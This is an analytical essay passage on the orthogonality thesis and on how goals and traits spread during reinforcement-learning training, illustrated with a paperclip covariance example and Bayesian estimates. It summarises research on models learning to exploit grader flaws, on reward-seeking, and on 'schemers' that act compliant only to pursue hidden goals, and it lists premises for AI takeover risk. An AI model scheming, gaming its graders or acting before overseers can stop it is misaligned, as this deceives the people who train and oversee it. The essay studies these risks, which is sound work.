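Here *s* is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and *w* is the factor by which training multiplies the answer's probability. Their covariance is the average of *w* × *s* minus the product of their averages. It is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain probability.

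Suppose a model's answers to some arithmetic questions are divided as follows.

| | Mentions paperclips | Doesn't mention paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 20% |
| Wrong | 20% | 30% |

Half of the answers mention paperclips. The trainers reward only correctness, and one step of training multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and every wrong one by 0.8. Afterwards, the share that mentions paperclips is

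0.30 × 1.2 + 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.52.

The average of *w* is 1, so the covariance is 0.52 − 1 × 0.5, or 0.02, which matches the rise of two percentage points. Mentioning paperclips became more common because it happened to go along with correct answers, even though nobody rewarded the model for it. In one set of the paper's simulations, the models learn to earn reward in exactly the same way each time, but what happens to the trait depends on which answers show it.

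A final goal could spread or die out during training without making an agent any better or worse at thinking. A negative covariance between having the goal and being rewarded may arise because the trainers reward behaviour that conflicts with the goal, or because agents with the goal solve fewer problems. Only the second explanation would suggest that the goal itself makes agents less capable.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore why varied training might favour reward-seeking. If a model trains on 100 games, with ten rounds of each, a trick that works in only one game can earn reward in at most ten of the 1,000 rounds, while the habit of working out what the scorer rewards and doing it can earn reward in all of them. In the toy model, reward-seeking can outcompete such tricks even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough.

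Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research reports that after researchers trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its grading, the model's average shift towards what the grader liked rose from 33% to 86%. But in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried a similar test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. vigji did not find the rise in reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues had found in o3. So different training may produce different goals, which most people on both sides of the debate would expect.

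Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests one reason some goals might disappear during training. A "schemer" is an AI that behaves as its trainers want only so that it can pursue a hidden goal later. This requires an extra step of reasoning, roughly "seek reward only while this serves my long-term goal". If the AI never needs that step during training, it might gradually lose it and end up simply wanting whatever training selects for.

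During training the schemer is in effect a hired agent, since it earns reward for the sake of something else. If its extra reasoning takes time, an agent that wants reward for its own sake can earn it faster. That is consistent with the strong thesis, because the disadvantage comes from pursuing reward as a means, not from having a strange final goal. Redwood's suggestion would matter more if the hidden goal also made the agent worse at tasks that serve that goal.

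A real disadvantage can influence which systems people build without counting against the thesis. According to *Orthogonality is expensive*, the disadvantages of generality will help determine whether one system ends up doing almost everything or many specialists share the work. But versatile systems have those disadvantages whatever their goals are.

### Trivial, false or unintelligible

The AI researcher Nora Belrose says the orthogonality thesis is trivial if it means only that an intelligent agent could have any goal, and false if it is about how probable various combinations of intelligence and goals are. She finds any other reading unintelligible. Like Geraschenko's earlier dilemma, this is a fair challenge to anyone who switches between meanings without noticing.

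The strong thesis doesn't fit any of these descriptions. It is a claim about how much difficulty a goal adds to making an agent, rather than a bare claim of possibility or a claim about probability, and Christiano's scenarios show that people can understand what it would mean for it to be false. Belrose's charge is more effective against the weak thesis.

But even a trivial truth can be useful if someone's plans depend on denying it. A forum post replying to Belrose gives the young Yudkowsky as an example. He once argued that people should hurry to build a superintelligence because it would be better at finding and achieving the meaning of life, whether that turned out to be joy, truth or God. He changed his mind partly because he came to accept the orthogonality thesis, under which a superintelligence could understand perfectly well what people consider meaningful and still prefer to maximize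 the number of charged batteries.

Some commenters on the post doubted that the thesis deserved credit for refuting the young Yudkowsky's argument. You could reject his argument for other reasons, such as thinking that life has no meaning to discover. You could also accept the thesis and still rush to build AI, on the grounds that if an AI can have any goal, engineers need only give it a good one. Another commenter complained that the thesis is consistent with any probability of a bad outcome, from 0 to 1. These points are true, but the thesis can refute a plan without fixing that probability, just as the claim that some mushrooms are poisonous refutes a plan to eat them all, however many are poisonous.

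### The premise that an argument for AI risk needs

Some people move from the safe claim to a stronger one. According to *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, writers use the paperclip maximizer both to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values and to suggest, without argument, that a foolish goal would survive reflection. A critic in the comments reported that people often say "but orthogonality thesis!" when somebody suggests that an AI would adopt a complex and interesting goal. When asked, the critic couldn't name a case, so the report is weak evidence of how common the mistake is.

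Published examples are not always clear-cut. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes the best-known scenario of an AI takeover and adds, "Almost certainly, its aims would not be the same as humanity's aims." This is a claim about likelihood, which the orthogonality thesis alone can't support. The science communicator Robert Miles once asked why anyone should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space of goals without a specific reason. His question does add a further premise, that an AI's goal is like a random draw unless someone shows otherwise. But engineers train models on human writing and reward some behaviour over other behaviour, so they don't draw goals at random. They may still miss the target, but estimating how often requires studying their methods as well as the size of the space.

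An argument for AI risk therefore needs something like these premises:

1. A highly capable AI could have a goal whose pursuit would be disastrous for people.
2. The methods that people actually use have a substantial chance of producing such an AI.
3. That AI would be able to pursue its goal before anyone stopped it.

The weak thesis supports the first premise. The strong thesis gives some support to the third, because it implies that a dangerous goal need not make an AI less capable. Neither form supports the second, since both are compatible with harmful goals arising in one training run out of two or one in a billion. Research on how traits spread in training is useful for assessing the second premise, even though it doesn't test the thesis.

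The argument could also hold if the strong thesis were false. An AI that needed 20% more computing power because it wanted paperclips could still do great harm if its builders had given it ten times as much computing power as anyone else had. The case for worrying about AI therefore depends less on the strong thesis than either side sometimes assumes.

### When a rare goal counts against the thesis

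Suppose researchers carry out 1,000 training runs and get only three capable agents that want paperclips for their own sake. This may be because the trainers rewarded other things, or because wanting paperclips happened to go along with wrong answers, as mentioning them went along with right answers in the example above. It may also be because wanting paperclips made agents worse at their work, so that training weeded them out. Only the last explanation would make the rarity of these agents evidence against the strong thesis.

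Because the other explanations are so plausible, the rarity alone should not change anyone's mind much. Suppose you give the thesis a probability of 0.9. You think there is a 60% chance of seeing so few paperclip maximizers if it is true, and a 90% chance if it is false. Bayes's theorem then lowers your probability only to

(0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.86.

The researchers could rule out other explanations for why agents that want paperclips were rare. They could start with equal numbers of agents that want paperclips and agents that want money, give them all the same jobs, and reward good work with what each agent wants. They could also check that neither goal is correlated with unrelated bad habits. If the agents that want paperclips do as well as the others, they were rare before because of what the trainers rewarded.

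If they still fall behind and die out, that would be much more surprising to someone who believes the thesis. If the chance of this is 10% when the thesis is true and still 90% when it is false, your probability that the thesis is true falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The researchers should then look for the cause. If it is a fault in one architecture, they can repair it and try again, and your confidence should mostly recover. If it is something any design would need, as in Christiano's suggestion that even small components must reflect the whole agent's goal, your confidence should fall further.
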